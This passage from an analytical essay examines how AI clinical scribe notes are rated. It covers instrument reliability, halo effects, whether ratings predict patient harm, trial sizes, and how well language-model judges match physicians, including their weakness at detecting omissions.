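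This also helps explain why internal consistency was so high. Cronbach's alpha was 0.77 in the pilot test, where staff had corrected the summaries and their quality was fairly even, and 0.95 in the validation study. The Spearman-Brown formula can be applied to items as well as raters, and for seven items it implies that the average correlation between them rose from 0.32 to 0.73. The questions stayed the same, so the change in the texts is the most likely cause.

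Vasilev and colleagues treat the high alpha as evidence that the items consistently measure the same construct. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the instrument separates content from form. They acknowledge other limits, including the artificial differences in quality and that they did not assess agreement between experts. The only evidence on stability is from the pilot, in which 12 respondents rated the same summary twice, 10 to 14 days apart. The correlation between the two scores was 0.57.

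Vasilev and colleagues also describe QAMAI, an older questionnaire for rating AI answers to medical questions, whose six items formed a single factor. Three instruments with overlapping attributes have produced one, two and four factors. The number of factors seems to depend heavily on the items and the texts, so a hospital should not assume that a published structure will hold for its own summaries.

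### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences the scores for separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed it in ratings of people in 1920. Campbell and Fiske recount that he thought it unreasonable for ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices to correlate at 0.63.

Halo raises internal consistency without improving agreement. Suppose two physicians score four notes and give each note the same mark on every attribute:

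| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A, all attributes | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Physician B, all attributes | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The attributes vary together perfectly, so Cronbach's alpha across them is 1. The correlation between the two physicians is 0. The Melbourne ratings look much like this, with a high alpha and almost no agreement. However, differences in strictness can produce the same pattern.

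High correlations between attributes don't prove halo by themselves, because good texts are often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that trained human raters' marks for different traits correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, and explains most of this by real links between the skills. Residual halo is the correlation that remains after allowing for each essay's quality and each rater's strictness. For the same human raters, it was 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers analysed them alone, but 0.36 to 0.59 when they included language models in the analysis. Such figures are therefore not comparable across studies unless the studies used the same traits and the same analysis.

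ELEGANCE's alpha of 0.95 could come from halo, from summaries that really were good or bad at everything, or from both. Nobody can tell which without figures on agreement. The evidence against halo is stronger for the PDSQI-9, because halo would raise all the correlations between attributes, and their average is at most 0.24. The random mixture of instructions made the attributes vary separately in the texts, so physicians could score them separately, and on the whole they seem to have done so.

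### Fluent prose as a source of halo

Fluent writing is a likely source of halo in ratings of text by language models. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) cites psychological research showing that people tend to find statements truer and more useful when they are easier to process, and argues that evaluations need to separate fluency from correctness. Asking for separate scores isn't enough. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) cites work in which scores on separate criteria still correlated, which suggests that raters had trouble distinguishing the right content from good writing.

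Confident wording may have a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers prompted models to write more or less assertively and compared the errors crowdworkers found with those the researchers found. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was more assertive. More complex text had a similar but weaker effect. The models are now old and the raters were not clinicians, so the effect may differ in size for physicians reading notes.

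Language models have also made the quality of the prose a less useful clue to the quality of a clinical note. A clumsy note by a tired doctor may well be careless in other ways, so a reader who judges it partly by its prose will often be right. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), non-expert readers already could not tell GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes from those written by people. When every draft is fluent, readers cannot use fluency to judge whether, for example, the doctor examined the patient's chest.

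Clinicians don't always rate fluent text higher. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) had two clinical experts rate short invented patient histories. Some came from a detailed clinical specification and others from a bare request to a model, which tends to produce smooth but simple prose. The experts rated the smooth ones lower for clarity (2.30 against 2.88) and importance (2.23 against 2.94). Two raters are very few, and they were responding to missing clinical structure, which an expert can see in the text. An unsupported statement is harder to notice without checking the source. This may be why the physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues scored the models' answers as more correct than other physicians' when they rated whole answers.

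A direct test would vary accuracy and fluency independently. Researchers could write four versions of each note and have different physicians score each version for accuracy, with the transcript to hand. The results might look like this:

| | Fluent prose | Clumsy prose |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement supported | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Two unsupported statements | 3.6 | 2.8 |

In this invented example, two unsupported statements lower the accuracy score by 1.0 point, and clumsy prose lowers it by 0.8, although prose style should not affect the score. A fluent note with two unsupported statements therefore scores almost as high as a clumsy note with none. A known-groups comparison of fluent, correct notes with clumsy, incorrect ones would show a gap of 1.8 points. Nearly half of that gap comes from style, so it would look like stronger evidence of validity than it is.

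## Do higher ratings mean safer patients?

Even an accuracy score unaffected by fluent prose would measure only the text, but a hospital that picks an AI scribe by its scores usually hopes to reduce harm to patients. Medical researchers call a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest a surrogate. Blood pressure is a surrogate for stroke, and doctors trust it because many trials have shown that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes.

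Improving a surrogate measure may not improve the outcome, even when the surrogate predicts it well. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppress irregular beats. The drugs suppressed the beats, but in a large trial more patients died on them than on placebo.

Before a rating can serve as a proxy for safety, it therefore needs evidence for two claims. The first is that patients whose notes score badly come to more harm than similar patients whose notes score well. The second is that a change that raises scores, such as a new scribe or a better prompt, also reduces harm. A hospital that buys based on scores relies on the second claim, which is much harder to test. Both claims belong to the step that Kane calls extrapolation.

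### From an error in the draft to an injured patient

An error in a draft harms a patient only if the clinician who signs the note misses it, someone later consults the note on that point and acts on what it says or leaves out, and the action does damage. Suppose an AI scribe drafts 100,000 notes, which contain 2,000 seriously wrong statements and 2,000 serious omissions. Every figure in the table is invented.

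| Step | Wrong statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the drafts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The signing clinician misses the error | 20%, leaving 400 | 70%, leaving 1,400 |
| Someone later consults the note on that point | 30%, leaving 120 | 30%, leaving 420 |
| That person acts on it | 50%, leaving 60 | 50%, leaving 210 |
| The patient comes to harm | 10%, leaving 6 | 10%, leaving 21 |

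The scribe's errors harm 27 patients, 21 of them through omissions, even though a rater would find as many wrong statements as omissions in the drafts. The difference arises entirely at signing, because the doctor can see a wrong dose in the draft but has to remember the swollen lips that it left out.

Suppose a rival product makes only 1,000 wrong statements and has the same 2,000 omissions. Its drafts deserve higher ratings. But doctors who rarely find anything wrong may check less carefully. If they miss 45% of the wrong statements and 80% of the omissions, 450 + 1,600 = 2,050 errors stay in the signed notes. With the later steps unchanged, about 31 patients (2,050 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1) come to harm, four more than with the first product, even though the drafts have a quarter fewer errors.

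Doctors' attention may not fall that far in practice, but a hospital can find out only by studying signed notes. Ratings of drafts cover only the first row of the table.

### Physicians' notes and the quality of care

The most direct test of whether PDQI-9 scores track quality of care used notes that physicians wrote themselves. In *Association of note quality and quality of care*, Edwards, Neri and colleagues (2014) scored 239 outpatient notes by 111 physicians. The patients had diabetes or coronary artery disease and had seen a primary care physician, a cardiologist or an endocrinologist in 2010. The researchers compared the PDQI-9 scores with clinical quality scores for each disease, built from electronic record data.

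Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between the quality of notes and the quality of care for diabetes (−0.119, p = 0.065) or coronary disease (−0.124, p = 0.06). Both correlations were negative, although the researchers had expected better notes to go with better care.

With 239 notes, the 95% confidence interval for the diabetes figure runs from about −0.24 to 0.01. A strong positive link would have shown up, but unreliable scoring might have hidden a weak one. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a PDQI-9 score from one physician has a reliability of 0.17, the lowest value consistent with the 2012 validation study, and the clinical score has a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √(0.17 × 0.7) = 0.10. That is still above the interval, so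 poor reliability alone probably doesn't explain the result.

Confounding might cause good notes to go with poor clinical scores even if the notes helped patients. Endocrinologists tend to see the diabetic patients whose blood sugar is hardest to control, and a complicated patient may also prompt a more careful note. The published correlations do not separate the specialties.

I find another explanation, from the study itself, more persuasive. Laboratory results that indicate good care turned up more often elsewhere in the record than in the physician's note. A doctor who wants the latest blood-sugar result opens the results page, so leaving it out of the note does little harm. The lip swelling is different because a patient's account of one evening may exist only in the note. Edwards and colleagues' findings therefore apply best to routine care that structured data already supports, and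 less well to the facts that a scribe is most likely to lose.

The notes also had large gaps, with the reason for the visit missing from 10%, the medication list from 19.7% and the timing of follow-up from 18.0%. Significant copied and pasted material appeared in 10.5%, and each copy of an error gives another reader the chance to act on it.

Finally, the clinical scores are surrogates too. *Association Between Clinical Practice Group Adherence to Quality Measures and Adverse Outcomes* (Gilstrap, Chernew and colleagues, 2019) studied 652,258 adults with diabetes. Practices' performance on testing and disease-control measures explained 3.9% of the variation in hospitalisation rates, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. If PDQI-9 scores had correlated at 0.3 with such measures, and notes affected hospitalisation only through them, the correlation between PDQI-9 scores and hospitalisation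 would be about 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The negative result from Edwards and colleagues is therefore weak evidence against safety, just as a positive one would have been weak evidence for it.

### Discharge summaries and readmission

*Association of discharge summary quality with readmission risk* (Salim Al-Damluji, Dzara and colleagues, 2015) linked the quality of discharge summaries to readmission risk among patients hospitalized for heart failure. The team collected more than 1,500 summaries from 46 hospitals taking part in a telemonitoring trial. Co-author Leora Horwitz described the work in CardioExchange's *Low-Quality Discharge Summaries May Have Consequences* (2015).

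Horwitz and colleagues checked whether each discharge summary was prompt, went to the right physician and covered everything it should. No summary met all three criteria. The share of summaries finished on the day of discharge ranged from none at some hospitals to 98% at others. Patients were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days if their summary had gone to a clinician outside the hospital or included more of the key content. The researchers do not list promptness among the features associated with fewer readmissions.

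The main reason for doubt, which Horwitz raises, is that other hospital practices could account for the lower risk. A hospital that sends out complete summaries may also check medications carefully and telephone patients after they go home. A physician who commented on the interview objected that differences in severity of illness might explain the readmissions. Few summaries recorded the patient's condition (30.7%), fluid status (16.0%) or weight (15.7%) at discharge, so readers could not tell how ill the patients were. The physician also pointed out that the study checked for missing content but not accuracy.

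The evidence from other patients is mixed. In *Patient reported experiences and readmissions for people with diabetes-related foot disease*, patients in New South Wales who received no document summarising their care had a lower risk of readmission. The researchers suggest that these patients may have had more detailed explanations in person. It seems at least as likely that staff did not write a summary for simple cases. In either case, receiving a document can reflect other differences between patients or their care, and the same could be true of the heart failure summaries.

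Horwitz says that only a randomised trial could settle the matter and that it would be unethical. Assigning some patients to bad summaries would be unethical, but hospitals could improve their summaries ward by ward in random order, so that every ward eventually gets the better version. Yale-New Haven Hospital had recently rebuilt its template to add pending laboratory results and the last vital signs automatically, and to send the summary to the patient's own doctor. Introducing such a template ward by ward would test both content and delivery.

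Even with the confounding, the heart failure result fits the causal chain better than a link between style and outcomes would. The next doctor can't use a summary that never leaves the hospital's computer, and may not know to look for a test result if the summary doesn't list the pending tests. Clumsy sentences take longer to read but usually still contain the facts. This supports checking texts against a list of specific contents, as QNOTE does for outpatient notes. It also shows a limit of any instrument that rates a text alone, because no attribute of the PDQI-9 or the PDSQI-9 measures whether the text reached the person who needed it.

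### What trials of AI scribes measured

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to write notes as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The main outcome, time spent writing notes, fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with usual practice and did not change significantly with DAX.

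The evidence on accuracy comes from surveys. Physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale, and the averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally". According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the most common inaccuracies were omissions and pronoun errors. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

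Doctors can report only the inaccuracies they notice, and the ones that endanger patients are those they miss. The count of one mild event in about 15,000 visits with a scribe has the same weakness. If a doctor in another clinic prescribes a drug like lisinopril a year later because the note never mentioned swollen lips, nobody is likely to trace the reaction to the scribe. UCLA Health reports that the researchers want longer studies at several institutions that measure effects on the quality of care.

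Another randomised trial, led by Majid Afshar, used the PDSQI-9. According to Consultant360, a news site for clinicians, average scores on its attributes ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5, and the scribe reduced clinicians' exhaustion. These scores suggest the notes were good, but they would predict harm poorly. If raters gave whole numbers, an average of 4.99 means that at most about one note in a hundred scored below 5 on that attribute, which leaves almost no variation to compare with what happened to the patients.

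*Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters*, a September 2026 study across several hospitals and professions, assessed documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients. It concludes that the scribe reduces the burden of documentation. The researchers compared periods before and after the scribe was introduced, so other changes between them, such as in staffing or the mix of patients, could also have affected the notes. A rise in rated note quality in such a study would still be a rise in a surrogate for patient safety, not in safety itself.

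A scribe can also make errors and still be safer than the handwritten notes it replaces. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared a scribe's notes with handwritten ones from the same encounters and discusses the results for low- and middle-income countries. The scribe's notes scored higher in 48 encounters and tied in one, averaging 4.9 against 2.9 for the handwritten notes. Clinically significant errors were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes. This agreement between ratings and errors gives the ratings some support, but the gap in quality was far wider than it would be between two good scribes.

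Reviews of the field describe the evidence as thin. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that University of Edinburgh researchers reviewed 27 papers and found less evidence on the risks of scribes than their wide adoption would suggest. *Beyond Time Saved*, an evaluation framework from October 2026, cites a review of 23 studies, most of low methodological quality, whose pooled result concerns documentation workload. The most important gap is that no study so far seems to have followed rated, model-written notes forward to safety events.

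### Whether clinicians catch the errors

The signing step has received more attention. Researchers can study it by planting errors in drafts and watching what clinicians do. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this in a simulation with drafted replies to patients, and the clinicians missed some of the errors. A simulation gives researchers a known list of errors, which a live clinic never does. But participants know they are being studied and have no patients waiting, so they may check more carefully than usual.

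*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies to patients. Most of the studies used simulated or de-identified messages, and raters often judged the drafts comparable to clinicians' replies or better. In live pilots, though, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. An unsent draft can't harm anyone, so a rating averaged over all drafts includes many that carry no risk. The drafts clinicians send may be better than average or only more convincing.

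The best figures for visit notes come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In it, 31 physicians checked draft notes from their own visits, usually on the same day, and graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error graded 4 or 5. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

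The company that made the scribe also supplied editing data for 960 notes, of which physicians left 143 (14.9%) unedited. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the others, 0.053 × 0.149 = 0.8% of notes, or about 60 of the pilot's 7,545, would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The true number could be lower, because physicians may have left notes unedited when they were correct. It could also be higher, because a physician can edit a note and still miss a serious error, such as a wrong dose.

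The pilot also shows how a combined score can fail as a surrogate even when the raters find the errors. Taylor and colleagues scored each draft on four types of error, taking off 0.2 points for each grade of severity, and added the results to give a total out of 4. A draft with a single error of the highest severity therefore loses one point and scores 3. Only 11 drafts scored below 3, but 19 contained a serious error, so a hospital that investigated only drafts below 3 would have missed at least eight drafts with serious errors.

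The amount of editing is also a poor stand-in for safety. Ear, nose and throat surgeons changed more of the text than any other specialty with data, a median of 34.4% of words compared with 8.3% in family practice. Yet they gave a perfect 4 to all 26 drafts they rated. They were probably rewriting for style or adding detail that they did not count as an omission, though the pilot included only three of these surgeons, so their habits may not be typical. Correcting a tenfold dose error, from "50 mg" to "5 mg", changes only one word in a note of several hundred.

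Both the quality ratings and the edits in this pilot depend on the treating physician. The same is true of *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, in which clinicians audited random notes of their own and considered the scribe safe as long as they examined every note before submitting it. According to the paper, independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary. That seems too pessimistic, because an outside reader needs the recording and the signed note, not knowledge of how the model works. The real obstacles are patients' consent to keep recordings and the cost of the readers' time.

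### How large a trial of harm would have to be

Researchers could bypass surrogates by randomly assigning clinicians to different scribes and counting the patients who come to harm. The arithmetic explains why they rarely try. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

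The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose 1% of encounters lead to harm and a better scribe cuts this by a quarter, to 0.75%. The numerator is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.00744) = 0.136 and the denominator is 0.0025² = 0.00000625, so each arm needs about 21,800 encounters.

The size depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In the table, each outcome falls by a quarter.

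| Outcome | Fall in the rate | Encounters per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days after heart failure | 25% to 18.75% | 680 |
| Harm in 1% of encounters | 1% to 0.75% | 21,800 |
| Harm from the scribe's errors in the invented example above | 0.027% to 0.020% | 814,000 |

The first rate is close to the one that *Postdischarge Environment Following Heart Failure Hospitalization* (Hersh, Masoudi and Allen, 2013) reports for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Because readmission is common, a study of 1,500 discharge summaries had a reasonable chance of finding a link. Harm from a visit note is much rarer, so a study of the same size would almost certainly be unable to show whether a link exists.

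In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, physicians used DAX in only 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, which reduced the trial's power to detect a change in harm. If a scribe lowers harm from 1% to 0.75% only in the visits where physicians use it, the rate for the whole DAX arm falls to 0.916%, and detecting that takes about 212,000 visits per arm. The trial had 24,696 visits in one scribe arm and 23,653 in the other, which might have been enough to detect a fall to 0.75% across the whole arm.

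The other problem is clustering. Patients of the same doctor resemble one another, and one careless doctor can cause several of the injuries, so each additional patient of that doctor adds less information than a patient of a new doctor. If each doctor contributes m visits, and differences between doctors account for a share ρ of the variance in harm, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Each doctor in the DAX arm had about 310 visits. If ρ is 0.01, the factor is 1 + 309 × 0.01 = 4.09, and the required sample rises from 21,800 to about 89,000 visits per arm, which would take nearly 290 doctors per arm.

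Researchers also have to detect any harm. Hospitals learn of many injuries through voluntary reports, which miss some. A trial that misses half of the injuries needs roughly twice as many patients. Reviewing 40,000 charts would find more injuries but would cost far more than the trial itself.

### Outcomes closer to the patient than a draft's rating

Counting the errors left in signed notes is probably the most useful intermediate step. Readers compare the signed note with the recording, as CREOLA's doctors did with drafts, so the count includes errors the clinician did not fix. If 20% of signed notes contain a clinically relevant error with one scribe and 15% with another, the formula gives about 900 notes per arm, before adjusting for clustering. Clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error, so the same readers should check notes from both scribes without knowing which is which.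 Errors in signed notes are still a surrogate, but unlike draft ratings, they take the doctor's checking into account.

Corrections are easier to collect, because the record already stores the draft, the signed version and any later amendment. A reader can then separate changes of style from changes of fact. But a high number of factual corrections can mean that the scribe made many errors or that the doctor checked the draft carefully, so corrections are informative only when compared with the errors that remain. If doctors corrected 80 errors and readers find 20 more in the signed notes, the doctors caught 80%, which is a direct estimate of the first uncertain step in the chain.

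Later changes in treatment are even closer to patient harm. Researchers could look for patients who received a drug again after a doctor had stopped it for a reaction, patients who never had a test that the doctor promised during the visit, or pharmacists' queries about a dose. Computers can search prescriptions and test orders for thousands of patients, which keeps the cost down. But if the scribe left out the reaction, the record contains no sign that the new prescription was a mistake, so the search has to start from the recordings of visits, or at least a sample of them.

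A case-control study could test whether low ratings are linked to patient harm. Researchers would compare patients who came to harm with similar patients who did not, and raters would score the signed notes from their preceding visits. This avoids rating thousands of notes and waiting for rare injuries. Suppose 12% of the notes in the harmed group fail on accuracy, compared with 5% in the other group. Detecting that difference takes 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.0475) / 0.07² = 245 notes in each group, which a handful of trained physicians could score in a few weeks. At a harm rate of 1%, a hospital system would accumulate enough cases in about 24,500 encounters.

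This design can't show that better scores cause less harm, because sicker patients have both more complicated notes and more injuries. Matching patients on age, diagnoses and medication would remove only part of that difference. The raters must also not know which patients were harmed, since a reader who knows that a woman's airway closed will look much harder for the missing sentence about her lips.

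## Can a language model rate in the clinician's place?

The physicians who validated the PDSQI-9 spent roughly 140 hours producing 779 ratings, at about 11 minutes each. Few hospitals could repeat that whenever a vendor updates its model. Checking facts takes even longer. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours comparing 13,290 statements about hospital stays with the patients' records.

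An LLM judge, a language model that applies a rating instrument in place of a human rater, can score a summary for a few cents. But the validity evidence for the PDSQI-9 comes from physicians' scores, and a judge's 4 for "accurate" may not mean the same thing as a physician's.

### How a judge receives the instrument

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes the most direct attempt to replace the PDSQI-9's raters. The researchers, some of whom work for Epic, gave each language-model judge the same material as the physicians: the patient's notes, the summary and the intended reader's specialty. The prompt listed each attribute in a labelled block with its definition and the meaning of every score, and specified a fixed, machine-readable format for the scores. Some versions also included up to five example evaluations.

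The researchers advise hospitals to delete attributes they don't need but to leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. More detailed instructions can make a language-model judge less accurate. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges on German hospital texts, partly with attributes adapted from the PDSQI-9. Adding the codebook used to train the human raters increased every judge's average error on the five-point scales. Adding example judgements reduced the error for three of the six.

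### Agreement with the PDSQI-9's physicians

The researchers tested the judges on 40 of the summaries from the validation study. For each attribute of each summary, they compared the physicians' median score with the judge's median score over seven runs.

| Judge | Reported ICC | ICC for one set of scores | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples | 0.818 | 0.69 | 0.677 |
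| o3-mini, several copies in discussion | 0.768 | 0.62 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | 0.62 | 0.613 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.58 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.57 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.20 | 0.151 |

The paper presents 0.818 as comparable to the physicians' 0.867. Both figures are ICC(3,k), but 0.867 is the reliability of the average of five physicians' scores, while 0.818 is that of the average of two sets of scores, the physicians' and the judge's. Nobody plans to use that second average. For a single set of scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.818 / (2 − 0.818) = 0.69, close to Krippendorff's alpha.

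Mixtral's alpha is much lower than its ICC because Mixtral typically scored a point higher than the physicians, and this form of the ICC ignores differences in strictness. Scores from o3-mini usually matched the physicians' or were one point higher. A hospital that applied a pass mark to such scores would therefore pass some summaries that its physicians would have failed.

The agreement figures also seem to pool all the attributes. The confidence interval for 0.818 runs from 0.772 to 0.854, about as narrow as 300 pairs of scores would give, and there were only 40 test summaries. Pooling can make a poor judge look good. Suppose that physicians and a judge score two summaries on two attributes:

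| | Comprehensible, summary 1 | Comprehensible, summary 2 | Cited, summary 1 | Cited, summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The judge ranks the summaries in the wrong order on both attributes. The correlation across the four pairs of scores is still 0.8, because both raters score "comprehensible" higher than "cited". The paper's tables give no separate ICC for "accurate" or "thorough", the two attributes that matter most for safety.

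Rating with a language model clearly saves time and money. One evaluation by o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, compared with about 10 minutes and $50 for a physician paid $300 an hour. Reaching the published level of agreement takes seven runs, which raises the cost to 35 cents.

The researchers then tried the method on a second task, 31 summaries that listed patients' active problems, drawn from another hospital's records. The best judge was again o3-mini, with an ICC of 0.710, or 0.55 for one set of scores. This tested the prompting method, not the PDSQI-9, because the second task had its own rubric and the judge also received an expert's list of the correct diagnoses. These figures are all for models from early 2025 or before, so current models may well agree with physicians more closely.

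### The limit that clinicians set

A judge can't agree with clinicians' scores better than the reliability of those scores allows. The limit comes from the attenuation formula, which also applied to the comparison of PDQI-9 scores with the quality of care:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the clinicians' scores)

One physician's accuracy scores on the PDSQI-9 have a reliability of 0.43. A perfect language model judge, with a true correlation and a reliability of 1, would correlate with those scores at √0.43 = 0.66. It would correlate at 0.89 with the average of five physicians' scores, which has a reliability of 0.791. A team that tests a judge against one physician could therefore reject an excellent judge.

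The limit explains little of o3-mini's shortfall. The 200 summaries received 779 ratings, so each had about four raters. One physician's overall reliability is 0.57, so the average of four has a reliability of 4 × 0.57 / (1 + 3 × 0.57) = 0.84. A perfect judge could therefore have reached √0.84 = 0.92, compared with about 0.69 for o3-mini.

The same formula predicts that one more physician's agreement with those four would have been √(0.57 × 0.84) = 0.69. By this rough calculation, o3-mini agreed with the panel about as well as another physician would have. That fits the study's finding that replacing any one physician with the judge did not significantly change the panel's ICC.

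Some studies report language model judges that agree with clinicians more often than clinicians agree with one another. Pakull and colleagues cite a fact-checking system that matched clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the best agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. A system can do this without being more accurate than a clinician. Suppose clinicians each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly and err independently. Any two agree 82% of the time, but one clinician agrees with the majority answer of three others 88% of the time, because the majority is right more often than any one of them.

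### Stable scores and consistent mistakes

Adding physicians to a panel makes its average rating more reliable, but averaging repeated ratings from the same language model reduces only the errors that vary from run to run.

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models score the same text and how closely their scores match those of experts. Four models scored 122 short case summaries written by medical students on a six-item rubric, five times under each of four prompts. Two experts had already agreed on a score for every item.

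| Model and prompt | Agreement between runs (Fleiss' kappa) | Exact match with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, rubric only | 1.00 | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, examples with reasons | 0.99 | 71% |
| Mistral Large, examples with reasons | 0.80 | 77% |
| Mistral 7B, examples with reasons | 0.52 | 60% |

With only the rubric, Claude gave virtually identical scores in all five runs but differed from the experts on four items in ten, so averaging the runs would not have helped. The most consistent model was not the one closest to the experts. Agreement was generally better on the two yes/no items, one of which was factual accuracy, than on the items with three levels, such as how well the student had narrowed down the diagnosis. The students' statements are much shorter than a chart summary, so the percentages may not hold for model-written text. The five runs also took place within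 an hour or two, so they don't show whether scores stay the same after a vendor updates the judge.

A judge's mistakes matter most when they all go in one direction. Pakull and colleagues replaced the human panel with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the judge that had best matched the experts on scored attributes. It chose a different score in 57.2% of cases. On summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports, it overrated "accurate" by 0.66 points on average and underrated "thorough" by 0.48. Yet judges in the same study reached agreement coefficients as high as 0.87 on these summaries. The coefficient penalises the square of the difference, so on a five-point scale a score one point off still gets 94% of full credit.

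The judges also favoured machine-written text more than clinicians did. Clinicians preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, and gpt-oss-120b chose it in 66.3%. Pakull and colleagues tested only open models that a European hospital can run on its own computers, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn of similar biases in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies published up to February 2026. They write that judges may prefer longer answers, the first answer in a pair, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from related models. Where studies compared a judge with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, for example, a judge that sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into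 four categories matched physicians 93.1% of the time.

Biases that clinicians share with the judge are harder to detect. The attenuation formula assumes that their errors are unrelated. If both overrate the accuracy of fluent notes, their scores will agree with each other more than with the facts.

### Omissions

An LLM judge can check every sentence in a note for support, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference. They also carried out the census of three AI scribes, and their company runs its own LLM judges.

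The researchers built 500 pairs of visit notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single flaw. The flaw was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They tested eight judge designs, which varied in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how many times it ran. For added or altered facts, the judges ranked the flawed note below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would produce 50%. Two of the designs showed the same gap when run on a Gemini model.

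In a clinic, the judge has no sound version of the note to compare with, so it must assess one note at a time. The table applies three of the judges' results to 1,000 notes, 154 of which have an omission, the same share as in the team's census.

| Judge | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the note is supported and complete, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% | 65 | 272 |
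| Lists the transcript's facts, then checks them, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 57 | 52 |
| Lists the facts and checks each one in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 38 | 23 |

With the first judge, only 19% of the flagged notes would have an omission, barely more than the 15.4% in a random sample. Rewording the prompt, adding votes and having software optimise the prompt did not produce a usable detector. Listing the facts first helped because the judge could then look up each fact instead of searching for something missing. But the better of these two methods still missed 63% of the flawed notes, and neither handled facts that the note still mentioned elsewhere.

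These results have limits. The eight designs had no allowance for reasoning, and the prompt in the second row improved markedly once it was given one. Fox and colleagues chose the flagging rules for the last two rows after seeing the data, and the rules did not transfer to notes from real scribes. The methods also resemble the way the team built its test notes. But Genovese and colleagues describe a study with similar results, in which five judges of answers to patients' questions averaged 95% accuracy on incorrect content and 68% on missing content.

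Clinicians also miss omissions, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing drafted replies to patients caught about a quarter to a third of each kind. Replacing physicians with a language model judge could therefore change which errors get through, even if the total stayed the same.

Clinicians can also supply the facts that the models check for. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), they define the key facts for each case, which serve as a rubric, and several models vote on whether the summary includes each one.

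### Omissions mistaken for unsupported content

A judge may also detect an omission but record it under the wrong attribute. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, ran a test of this kind with Philips. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, a judge assessed the concluding summaries of radiology reports for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and groundedness (whether the source supports every statement). Philips planted five types of error in 20 real and 20 synthetic reports and ran each evaluation ten times to measure how much the results varied.

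According to the census by Fox and colleagues, the language model judge treated omissions as a failure of groundedness, while radiologists distinguished between the two. If a summary left out a lung nodule, such a judge could mark it down for unsupported content even though every sentence was true. Identical scores across ten runs would not reveal the mistake. A vendor who relied on the score would look for invented findings and leave the omission uncorrected.

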